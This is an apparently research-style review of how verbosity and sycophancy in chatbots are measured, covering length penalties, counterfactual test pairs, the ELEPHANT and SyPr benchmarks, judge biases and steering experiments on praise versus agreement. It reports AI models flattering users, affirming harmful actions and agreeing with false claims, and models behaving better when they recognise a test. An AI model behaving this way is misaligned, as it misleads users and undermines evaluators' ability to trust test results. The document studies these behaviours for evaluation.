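Only some more recent judges favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama model and two others preferred answers padded with filler, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a measure where positive values indicate a preference for length. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer had been cut off, every judge chose the longer, complete one at least 88% of the time.

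*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar split among reward models. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores. Developers had trained several newer ones on data chosen to remove that bias, and these gave wordy answers lower scores instead. They sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a correct one, so training a chatbot with them could make it both briefer and less accurate.

### What else a length penalty can change

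Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when a developer penalises length directly. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO and changed the reward to

r′ = r − λn / 100,

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 8, an answer of 170 tokens loses 2.7 points less than one of 204 tokens. The researchers ran the training four times for each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8.

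| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The model wrote 17% less, but also got more trivia questions wrong and became more confident. The same training without the penalty did not cause these problems. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the fix had worked.

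Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. A sentence such as "I'm not certain of the date" adds tokens, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A model trained to be brief may therefore drop the caveats readers need along with the stacked caveats they complain about. The experiment used one small model and a crude penalty on every token, so a commercial developer could get better results with a more selective method.

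Shorter answers could also be more sycophantic. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt, which may be because disagreement takes more explaining. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to pressure.

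### Brevity settings and instructions

A developer can also ask for shorter answers without retraining the model. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5 that lets companies using its API choose low, medium or high. A year later, it added a slider to ChatGPT that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The slider may also affect length, since OpenAI expects more thought to produce a more comprehensive answer.

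Anthropic used the system prompt to tell Claude Opus 4.7 to keep its responses "focused and concise" and to state any caveats briefly, as Willison reported in April 2026. In the September prompt for Fable 5.1, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic went further and told Claude to answer requests for an explanation with "a high-level summary unless an in-depth one is specifically requested".

That last rule reduces content as well as padding. If a student asks how vaccines work, Claude should now give a summary, even if every sentence of a longer explanation would have been useful. So shorter answers from Fable 5.1 would not show that it had become less verbose.

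### Offers at the end of an answer

A closing offer is often padding, but it can also mean the chatbot hasn't finished the job. Suppose a user asks for help declining a wedding invitation. The chatbot explains what a polite refusal should contain and then asks, "Would you like me to draft it?" Deleting the question would shorten the answer, but the user would still have no draft.

Anthropic addressed this problem separately from length in the Opus 4.7 prompt. The prompt told Claude to attempt a task even when minor details were missing, and to finish it "rather than stopping partway". It also told Claude not to "try to elicit another turn" from users who were ready to end the conversation, but this did not rule out offers to other users.

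Fable 5.1 still made such offers. When Willison asked it for a child's birthday banner, it drew one and then asked whether to add the child's name or age or change the colours. According to an AI-generated summary on Willison's site, Anthropic had dropped earlier rules against inviting users to continue the conversation. One reply can't show how often Fable 5.1 makes such offers, and some users would welcome them.

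How often users accept an offer is a poor measure of whether it was useful. The person with the wedding invitation would probably say yes, but only because the first answer was incomplete. A developer could instead sort offers by whether the user had already asked for what was offered. If they had, the model should have done it straight away. Otherwise, the offer may tell the user about something they didn't know the chatbot could do.

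### How much shorter the answers became

OpenAI promised "more focused answers" when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. To illustrate the change, it gave an example in which a user asked whether they could cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work "without getting soaked", then said they would leave at around 5:30. The word counts below exclude numerals, symbols and a weather graphic.

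| Measure | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words in the first answer | 174 | 69 |
| Words in the second answer | 161 | 48 |
| Bullet points in both answers | 9 | 0 |
| Closing offers | 0 | 1 |

The newer model used 65% fewer words and no bullet points, but it was the only one to make a closing offer, proposing to watch the forecast and asking "Want me to?" Counting only closing offers would therefore have made the newer model look worse.

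OpenAI chose the example, so it isn't evidence of average length. The difference between models can also depend on what people ask, as the mixed results for GPT-5.5 Instant showed.

Token totals can also mislead because, as Wu and colleagues point out, they may include the model's reasoning as well as the answer the user reads. For example, the announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes a customer, Higgsfield AI, which found that the model completed the company's most complex creative work with up to 20% fewer tokens than other models.

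### Short answers that are hard to read

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters and to avoid repeating information the task didn't require. On 22 September 2026, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained them with methods similar to Astra's. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave them Astra's communication style and expected "more clarity and fewer low-value details".

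Wu and colleagues describe OpenAI's note on communication as a set of goals with selected side-by-side examples, covering stock terms, awkward phrasing and unnecessary detail. The note didn't report how often either model wrote clearly. On the day of the release, a Hacker News user complained that Astra's writing was denser than that of earlier GPT models and took more effort to read, and guessed that the denser style was meant to save tokens. The post didn't include full prompts or answers, but a lower word count could hide the problem it describes.

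Claude's users call a similar problem "Claudish", a term that a blogger at slhck.info tentatively attributes to Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. Some of the complaints in the blog post are about stock phrases, such as "Honest caveat", and others are about compressed half-sentences full of technical terms, such as a warning that "a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The blogger found that asking for plain English in the system prompt did not always help.

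The author suspects that Claude writes this way more often after long reasoning or many tool calls. Anthropic's brevity instructions can't fully explain the habit, because the author also saw it in Claude Code, which those instructions don't cover.

Some Claudish text is hard to follow because Claude misjudges what the reader already knows. When the author asked Claude to revise a report, it wrote the new version for someone who had read the old one. It labelled findings "Revised" or "Retracted", and in one title it described a cause as "misstated" before explaining what the cause was. To fix this, Claude would need to add some information as well as remove the document's history.

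Anthropic responded to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Wu and colleagues report that the company promised the model would put its main point earlier. They also found posts by several users who thought the new model wrote more clearly, though the posts didn't include complete examples.

### Measuring the text a reader could do without

A direct measure of verbosity is the share of an answer that someone could delete without losing anything the reader needs:

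D = 1 − (words in the shortest sufficient version / words in the answer)

Before looking at any answers, the tester should list what the reader needs. To find the shortest sufficient version of an answer, the tester then deletes whole sentences or clauses without rewriting the rest. The tester should also measure the share of the listed points that a reader understands, because otherwise an answer that left out half the information could get a perfect score.

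Suppose a traveller asks for the latest train that reaches Leeds by noon. They need to know that it is the 10:15, that they must change at York, and that the 9:45 is safer because the connection is tight. Before a fix, the chatbot answers:

"You want to know the latest train that reaches Leeds by noon. The latest train is the 10:15, changing at York. The connection is only six minutes, so the 9:45 is safer. Train times can change, so it's best to check before you travel. Would you like me to plan your return journey?"

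The developer then removes the restatement, the general caveat and the closing offer, but the chatbot fills the space with other text:

"The latest train is the 10:15, changing at York. The connection is only six minutes, so the 9:45 is safer."

A third version is as short as possible: "10:15 York-change, six-minute risk; 9:45 dominates." The table compares these answers with one containing only the two necessary sentences. The figures for understanding are invented.

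| Answer | Words | Deletable share | Needed points understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fix | 51 | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Markers removed | 51 | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Compressed | 6 | 0% | 2 of 3 |
| Two necessary sentences | 20 | 0% | 3 of 3 |

Removing the markers was cosmetic, since the traveller still has to read 31 unnecessary words. Ranking the answers by word count would put the compressed one first, even though the traveller might not understand "dominates".

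The results depend on the list of needs. Advice to check train times is unnecessary on an ordinary day but important during a strike, so the person who writes the list has to know the subject. Repetition can also help someone who is learning. A tester can check whether it does by giving the full and shortened versions to different readers and comparing how well they answer questions about the content. A language model could do the deleting on a larger scale, but the tester would need to compare its choices with people's, because judges differ so much in their attitude to length.

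To apply the same method to OpenAI's cycling example, suppose the cyclist needed to know only that they would probably stay dry, that there would be a headwind and that they should bring a light jacket. About 86% of GPT-5.5 Instant's first answer could then be deleted, compared with 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The number of deletable words fell much more, from 149 to 52, so the newer answer would have given the cyclist much less to read.

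But GPT-5.5 Instant had also mentioned an official warning about high surf and rip currents, in case the cyclist planned to stay at the beach. GPT-5.6 Sol left this out. If the cyclist needed the warning, just 70% of the older answer could have been cut, and only that answer covered everything they needed to know.

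## Tests of behaviour that do not depend on wording

To find out whether a fix changed how readily a chatbot agrees with users, a tester needs to know how the model would have answered if the user had held a different view. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that calling an answer sycophantic is a claim about cause, because it implies that the model would have answered the same question differently for another user.

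Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists agreeing with false claims, praising users excessively and withholding criticism. The procedure below tests for the first, and the published benchmarks described after it mostly deal with the others.

### A test for agreement, step by step

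Suppose a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. The tester first asks the model neutrally which number is larger. If the model doesn't know, a wrong answer later may reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to stay correct when the answer options swap places. Without the neutral question, an update that only taught the model more arithmetic could appear to have made it less sycophantic.

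Another test uses counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the view the user states. One prompt begins "I think 0.11 is larger" and the other "I think 0.9 is larger". If the developer has removed only a phrase, the model's answer will still follow the user's view. The pairs also detect a model that has learned to contradict everyone, because its answer changes to oppose whichever view the user states. XSTest applies the same idea to refusals by matching safe questions with dangerous ones.

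The tester should express the user's view in several ways, because phrasing affects the measured rate of sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research in which sycophancy was highest when users expressed conviction. *SyPS* (2026) uses eight versions of each item, including a neutral one, one in which the user is "completely sure" of having done "nothing wrong", and one that asks for the model's independent judgement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) repeats its items under casual, neutral and expert framings. Varying the wording exposes a fix that works only for the sentences the developer trained on.

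The number of attempts has to be the same for every model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts a question as sycophantic if at least one wrong opinion changes the answer. If each wrong opinion independently had a 10% chance of changing the answer, 27% of questions would count after three opinions, compared with 10% after one.

In the third step, the model answers correctly and the tester objects without giving a reason. "Are you sure?" may be enough. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a study in which that question changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven classification tasks. This step exposes a fix that changes only the first reply, such as a rule against praising the user's question. The tester also objects to some wrong answers to check that the model can still correct itself.

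The fourth step is marker-blind scoring, which means grading what an answer asserts with its characteristic phrases removed. For the question about decimals, a program can extract only the number the model chose. For longer answers, someone deletes or paraphrases the compliments and stock phrases before the grader sees the text. Deleting "You're absolutely right!" could remove the only sentence in which the model endorses the claim, so it is safer to replace it with "I agree." This step shows when an update has made the model sound calmer without making it less compliant.

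The tester then checks synonyms and other languages for habits that nobody has mocked. A developer who has suppressed "You're absolutely right!" may have done nothing about "Good catch". Wu and colleagues collected Chinese compliments such as "Your insight is incredibly sharp!", which a filter for English phrases would miss. The tester can count phrases in another language to see how far the change in wording extends, and repeat the pairs in that language to see how far the change in behaviour extends. If the model has become firmer only in English, the developer may have trained it only on English examples.

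Finally, the tester runs each test with and without the developer's system prompt. If the model resists false claims only when the prompt is present, the fix won't reach companies that build on the API.

### Two invented updates

Suppose a tester gives 1,000 pairs to a model and to two updated versions of it. A model yields if it can give the right answer but agrees with the user's false view.

| Measure | Before | Update A | Update B |
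| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers containing the phrase | 40% | 2% | 38% |
| Pairs on which the model yields | 30% | 28% | 12% |
| Fall in yielding | – | 2 points | 18 points |
| 95% margin of error on the fall | – | ±4 points | ±3.5 points |

The margin of error comes from the standard formula

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pairs on which each version yields and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs.

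Update A looks cosmetic. The phrase has almost disappeared, but the change in yielding could be anything from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 6. That range allows for a small improvement, but not the large one that the drop in the phrase would suggest. Update B made the model much firmer, although users who judge it by the phrase would see almost no difference.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent of one another and that the two versions' results are independent too. The first assumption fails if the tester wrote 100 questions and phrased each in ten ways. If the results for different phrasings of one question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the margins grow to about ±9 and ±8 points. Update B would still be a clear improvement, but the tester could conclude very little from the result for A.

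The second assumption fails when both versions answer the same questions, which usually narrows the margin of error. Suppose update A stopped yielding on 80 pairs and started yielding on 60 others. The fall is still 2 points, but the margin calculated from these changes is about ±2.3 points instead of ±4.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the neutral question as often as the opinionated one shows how many answers would have changed without any pressure.

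### Advice with no answer key

Many users ask about their relationships or their conduct, where the tester can't look up the right answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for such conversations. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to present. They tested 11 models on four datasets:

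- 3,027 requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be at fault
- 3,777 statements containing an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me"
- 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides

GPT-4o labelled whether each answer validated the user, avoided clear guidance or accepted the user's framing of the problem. Each score is the difference between the model's rate and the rate in human answers:

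S = average of (s_model − s_human),

where s is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Zero therefore means that the model behaves like the average person who answered. (For the assumptions there were no human answers, so the researchers used a baseline of 0.5.) On requests for advice, models validated the user 72% of the time and people 22%. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

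The fourth dataset is the strictest test. It starts with posts whose writers Reddit users had judged not at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view. The model under test had to reply with only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for at fault and not at fault. On average, models cleared both sides in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

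This is a counterfactual pair for moral judgement. A developer can't improve the result by removing compliments, because the answer contains none. But a model that told everyone they were at fault would get the best possible score, zero, so the tester also needs to check how often the model clears the person the community cleared.

The benchmark also provides an outside comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Except in the last row, the figures are percentage points above the baseline.

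| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation, requests for advice | 56 | 44 |
| Avoiding clear guidance, requests for advice | 78 | 32 |
| Accepting the framing, requests for advice | 34 | 22 |
| Accepting the framing, writers at fault | 34 | 41 |
| Accepting the framing, unsupported assumptions | 34 | 45 |
| Telling both sides they are not at fault | 40% | 22% |

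GPT-5 approved of both sides about half as often as GPT-4o, which a change of phrasing couldn't explain. It was also more direct, but it accepted the user's framing more often on two of the three datasets, so OpenAI's retraining did not reduce every kind of sycophancy. The test used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results don't measure the flattering update of April 2025 or its rollback.

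A model's rank on one kind of sycophancy may not predict its rank on another. Cheng and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in GPT-4o and the lowest in Gemini. *SycEval*, an earlier study by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, tested whether models keep to their answers in subjects such as mathematics and found the reverse, though it used a different Gemini model. A developer could therefore choose a benchmark on which its model looks good.

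### Whether a neutral tone protects users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measures how often models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the 11 models tested did so 49% more often than people did. They affirmed the writer in 51% of cases where Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. They also affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

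The researchers explain that agreement alone is too narrow a measure. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model has disagreed with the user. A test that measures only agreement would count this reply as a success, even though it may be what the user hoped to hear.

The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a chatbot's reply. The researchers separately varied whether the reply approved of the person's actions and whether its tone was warm and human or neutral and machine-like. People who read an approving reply rated themselves about 62% more "in the right" than those who read a disapproving one, and were about 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Tone had no significant effect on either result.

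This is the most direct evidence in these studies of how a cosmetic fix would affect users. A chatbot that keeps approving of bad behaviour in plainer language would probably mislead people about as much as before. But the experiment changed the whole tone of a reply rather than one stock phrase, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that tone has no effect. It also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may have come from disapproving replies making people more critical of themselves.

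The effects were smaller but still clear when 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Users in trials like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update may therefore prefer the more harmful model.

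### Measuring undeserved praise

With praise, the wording is part of the behaviour, so a test can't simply ignore it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compare the praise in an answer with what the user's contribution deserved. They call the measure SyPr. Its central formulas are

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W),

where P is the amount of praise in the answer, W the amount that is warranted, V the quality of the contribution and E the quality expected from that user. The function σ is the same as in the reward-model formula, and the researchers estimated α, β₀ and β₁ from human judgements. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combine the three.

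Suppose a child and a mathematics professor both work out 5 + 5 and get the same enthusiastic reply, with P = 0.8. If the formula gives W = 1.0 for the child and 0.1 for the professor, the excess is 0 for the child and 0.7 for the professor.

The benchmark has 13,200 combinations of users and contributions. GPT-5.4 gave excessive praise in 15.1% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The subject made a large difference. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where the quality of an argument is harder to judge.

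The models also adjusted their praise very little to what users deserved, which fits the definition of a verbal tic. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, the average amount warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the average amount given rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

A language model identifies praise by meaning, so replacing "Great question!" with "What a sharp observation!" should leave the score about the same. Deleting undeserved compliments would rightly lower the score, but the model being tested might still accept every false claim. A model that never praised anyone would also get a perfect score, because the formula doesn't penalise giving less praise than is deserved.

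SyPr agrees well with human judgement. When annotators had marked one answer as excessive and another as acceptable, SyPr gave the excessive one the higher score about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 70% of the time when asked to judge directly, and the ELEPHANT measures did so 76% of the time. The researchers had made those annotations themselves, but SyPr also agreed 84% of the time with two experienced schoolteachers who had not helped to develop it.

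### Asking people how sycophantic a chatbot seems

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire with 877 participants, who read conversations and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Three of the questionnaire's eight items measure uncritical agreement, for example by whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions. Three measure obsequiousness, including excessive flattery, and two measure excitement.

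In the second study, chatbots instructed to be sycophantic had an average overall score of 4.09, and those instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Suppose a developer made a cosmetic fix that reduced a sycophantic chatbot's obsequiousness and excitement to the challenging chatbot's levels but left its uncritical agreement unchanged at 4.46. Its overall score would fall to about 3.36, roughly halfway to the challenging chatbot's.

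Such a fix might also make people trust the chatbot more. In both studies that used the final scale, participants trusted chatbots less when they found them more obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust. These are only correlations, but they suggest that readers react to visible flattery and overlook the agreement. Publishing the three parts separately would make it clear when tone has improved but agreement has not changed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also rates agreement and flattery separately, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time on those measures.

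The table shows what would happen to each measure if a developer removed a flattering phrase and changed nothing else.

| Measure | Expected effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Counterfactual pairs, scored marker-blind | None |
| ELEPHANT, verdict on both sides | None |
| ELEPHANT, accepting the framing | Little or none |
| ELEPHANT, validation | May fall if the phrase affirmed the user's feelings |
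| *Science* paper, affirming the user's actions | Little, unless the phrase was the affirmation |
| SyPr | Falls if the phrase was undeserved praise |
| Social Sycophancy Scale, overall | Falls through obsequiousness and excitement |

### The correlation of 0.87

The April 2026 version of *The Rise of Verbal Tics* reported a correlation of −0.87 between sycophancy and how natural people found the text. Summaries of the paper cite the figure as 0.87, which is easy to mistake for a link between verbal tics and sycophancy. Wu and colleagues collected 160,000 interactions with eight models and had 120 people evaluate the models.

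Even a direct correlation between the paper's sycophancy score and its index of verbal tics would not have shown that models with more tics are more sycophantic, because the sycophancy score counted stock phrases and was one component of the index. A model that often began with "That's a great question!" would score higher on both, whether or not it ever accepted a false claim.

The human ratings avoid part of this problem. In the April tables, the share of a model's text made up of tics has a correlation of about 0.99 with how sycophantic people found the model. But the tics themselves may have created that impression. To show that tics go with sycophantic agreement, the researchers would have had to give the models false claims and grade the answers with the tics removed. They did not release the raw responses, so nobody else can do this.

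This account of verbal tics cites the October 2026 version throughout. That version is a literature review, for which the researchers collected no model responses and ran no study with participants. It proposes measuring repetition, appropriateness and the distortion of beliefs separately. The correlation of −0.87 comes from the earlier version and shouldn't be cited as a finding of the current one.

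### Judges that react to tone

Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and its biases can make a change in wording look like a change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gives in to the user in 30% of conversations both before and after an update, but always enthusiastically before and always calmly after. If the judge detects 90% of the enthusiastic cases and only 60% of the calm ones, the measured rate falls from 27% to 18%.

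The Social Sycophancy Scale provides evidence that automated judges exaggerate differences in tone. People rated the sycophantic chatbots only about 0.4 points higher on excitement than the challenging ones. When three language models did the rating on the same scale, the differences were 1.9 to 2.2 points. The models rated a larger set of conversations, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can replace human ones. That is reasonable for telling apart chatbots with opposite instructions, but the exaggeration could mislead a developer comparing two similar versions.

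Formatting can influence judges too. *Judging the Judges* gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. The fifth model, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

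A tester can measure a judge's bias before relying on its grades. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) changes an irrelevant feature of an answer while preserving its quality, so that any change in the judge's preference must come from that feature. It also shows how tone can pull a judge away from the true answer, by contrasting "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11" with an excited statement of the opposite. To test for sycophancy, the tester could ask the judge to grade two replies that agree with the same mistake, one in gushing wording and one in plain wording. If the grades differ, the judge needs text with the gushing wording removed, or a person needs to check its grades.

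### Training on the test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. Cheng and colleagues showed how easily training can change a score. Using 80% of the prompts from three of their datasets, they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer answers that validated users only when people had done so. On the remaining requests for advice, the trained model's validation score was −0.12, meaning it validated users less than people did, compared with 0.59 for the original model.

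The improvement partly carried over to other behaviour. The score for accepting unsupported assumptions fell from 0.32 to 0.11, but on requests for advice it barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.27. Training aimed directly at reducing acceptance of the user's framing didn't work, and those scores rose slightly on all three datasets. The validation-trained model failed to give a verdict on most prompts, so its apparent 10% rate of approving of both sides in conflicts is not evidence of better judgement.

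The researchers tested on prompts they had kept out of training, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts, and GPT-4o labelled both sets. The model may therefore have learned what GPT-4o counts as validation. A stronger test would use conversations from other sources and a different judge. Testers can also write new questions after a model's release and keep them private. If the model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned to handle the public questions specifically.

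### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of its evaluations. The title of *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) points to a related problem, in which a model adapts its answers to the person it thinks is testing it.

A model can appear to improve only because it recognises tests more often. Suppose two versions of a model both yield 30% of the time in conversations they treat as real and 5% of the time when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 10% of the test conversations and the new one recognises 50%, the measured rate falls from 27.5% to 17.5%, although users would see no change.

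Counterfactual pairs don't remove this problem, because a model may recognise both prompts in a pair as tests. An isolated question about decimals that follows a wrong opinion looks much like a test. The tester can make recognition less likely by placing the mistaken claim in the middle of an ordinary task, such as a long programming session, or by continuing real conversations, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting how often each version mentions one gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

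## Evidence from model internals and from controlled training

Benchmarks that ignore wording can show that a model flatters less after an update but accepts as many false claims as before. They can't show why only one behaviour changed, or whether a different fix would have changed both. To find out, researchers can adjust a model's internals to alter one behaviour and check whether the other changes too. They can also train copies of a model with one difference in the training and compare how the copies behave.

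### Praise and agreement inside a model

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and two colleagues investigated whether praise and agreement with false claims have a common cause inside a language model. They classified answers by whether the model agreed with the user and whether it was right. The examples in this grid use the problem 18 − 12.

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
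| --- | --- | --- |
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement (user says 6, model says 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user says 5, model says 5) |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement (user says 5, model says 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user says 6, model says 5) |

Praise is separate from the grid because any of the four answers can also include "You are brilliant." The researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that praise for such a simple sum would be undeserved. They varied the wording of the compliments and added lookalikes such as "That's a passable question", which is phrased like a compliment but doesn't flatter. Without these steps, the analysis might have detected a few stock phrases instead of praise in general.

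As mentioned earlier, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question had to pass two checks:

log P(right answer) − log P(best alternative) ≥ 1

share of right answers in 50 attempts ≥ 0.8

The first check requires the right answer to be at least 2.7 times as likely as any other. A model that gave the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time would pass, since the ratio is 3, but it would almost certainly fail the second check.

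The next step was to find where each behaviour appears in the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers recorded the hidden state h at the end of each answer and calculated a direction w for each behaviour:

w = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

For example, if each hidden state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (3, 1) with praise and (1, 1) without it, the direction for praise would be the difference, (2, 0). The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

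In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model represented agreement in much the same way whether or not the user was right. The cosine dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both agreement directions throughout, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, the largest of them Llama 3.3 70B, showed the same pattern.

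These cosines are weak evidence on their own. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so we would expect any two unrelated features to be nearly at right angles. The researchers also varied praise and agreement independently in their examples, whereas the two may often occur together in ordinary conversations. The cosines show that a model can represent the behaviours separately, but not that it uses them separately when it writes.

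### Changing one behaviour at a time

To test that, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the model was answering, a method known as steering:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points. The last column gives the largest change in either of the other two behaviours the researchers tracked, one of which was genuine agreement.

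| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In both Qwen models, steering one behaviour barely changed the others. The behaviours were less separate in Llama, where steering praise changed another behaviour about a fifth as much as it changed praise.

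In a further check on Qwen3-30B, the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the hidden states before steering. They could still change the target behaviour selectively, so the effect of its direction didn't depend on the other two.

If these results carry over to commercial models, a developer could suppress compliments without making the model less likely to accept false claims. The most direct test used 2,451 questions based on common misconceptions, such as a secret military base under Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced this to 45.3%, while steering against praise left it almost unchanged at 50.0%.

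This test is less conclusive than it looks because the dataset contained no praise, leaving little for steering against praise to remove. The small effect of steering against agreement also shows that finding a separate direction for a behaviour doesn't guarantee strong control over it. In the simpler experiments, the knowledge filter had left almost no sycophantic agreement, so the researchers could only increase it, whereas a developer would want to reduce it.

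Earlier researchers had successfully steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. The two results are compatible because a direction calculated from a mixture of flattering and yielding answers overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. If those two directions are equally strong and at right angles, the mixed one has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. A broad fix can therefore reduce both behaviours, even though a narrow one would change only flattery.

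A broad fix could also make the model push back more on users who are right. Suppressing agreement in the early layers would suppress it for true and false claims alike, because the model doesn't yet distinguish them there.

In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly. A monitor based on such directions could in principle warn a programmer that Claude had agreed sycophantically, even after "You're absolutely right!" had disappeared. But sycophantic agreement always endorses a falsehood and genuine agreement never does, so the monitor might partly be detecting false statements. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

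All of this evidence comes from open models, and most of it concerns simple facts. The researchers also ran multi-turn conversations in which users repeatedly pressed a false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering genuine agreement barely changed the timing. The two kinds of steering were less clearly separate in their effects on how often the model changed its position.

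The researchers' measure of praise is another limitation. In the main steering experiments, they made the model complete "you are …" with an adjective and had a classifier judge whether the result was flattering. This is very different from the unprompted compliments that users complain about. Steering also changes hidden states temporarily, while developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it.

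### Training models to sound warmer

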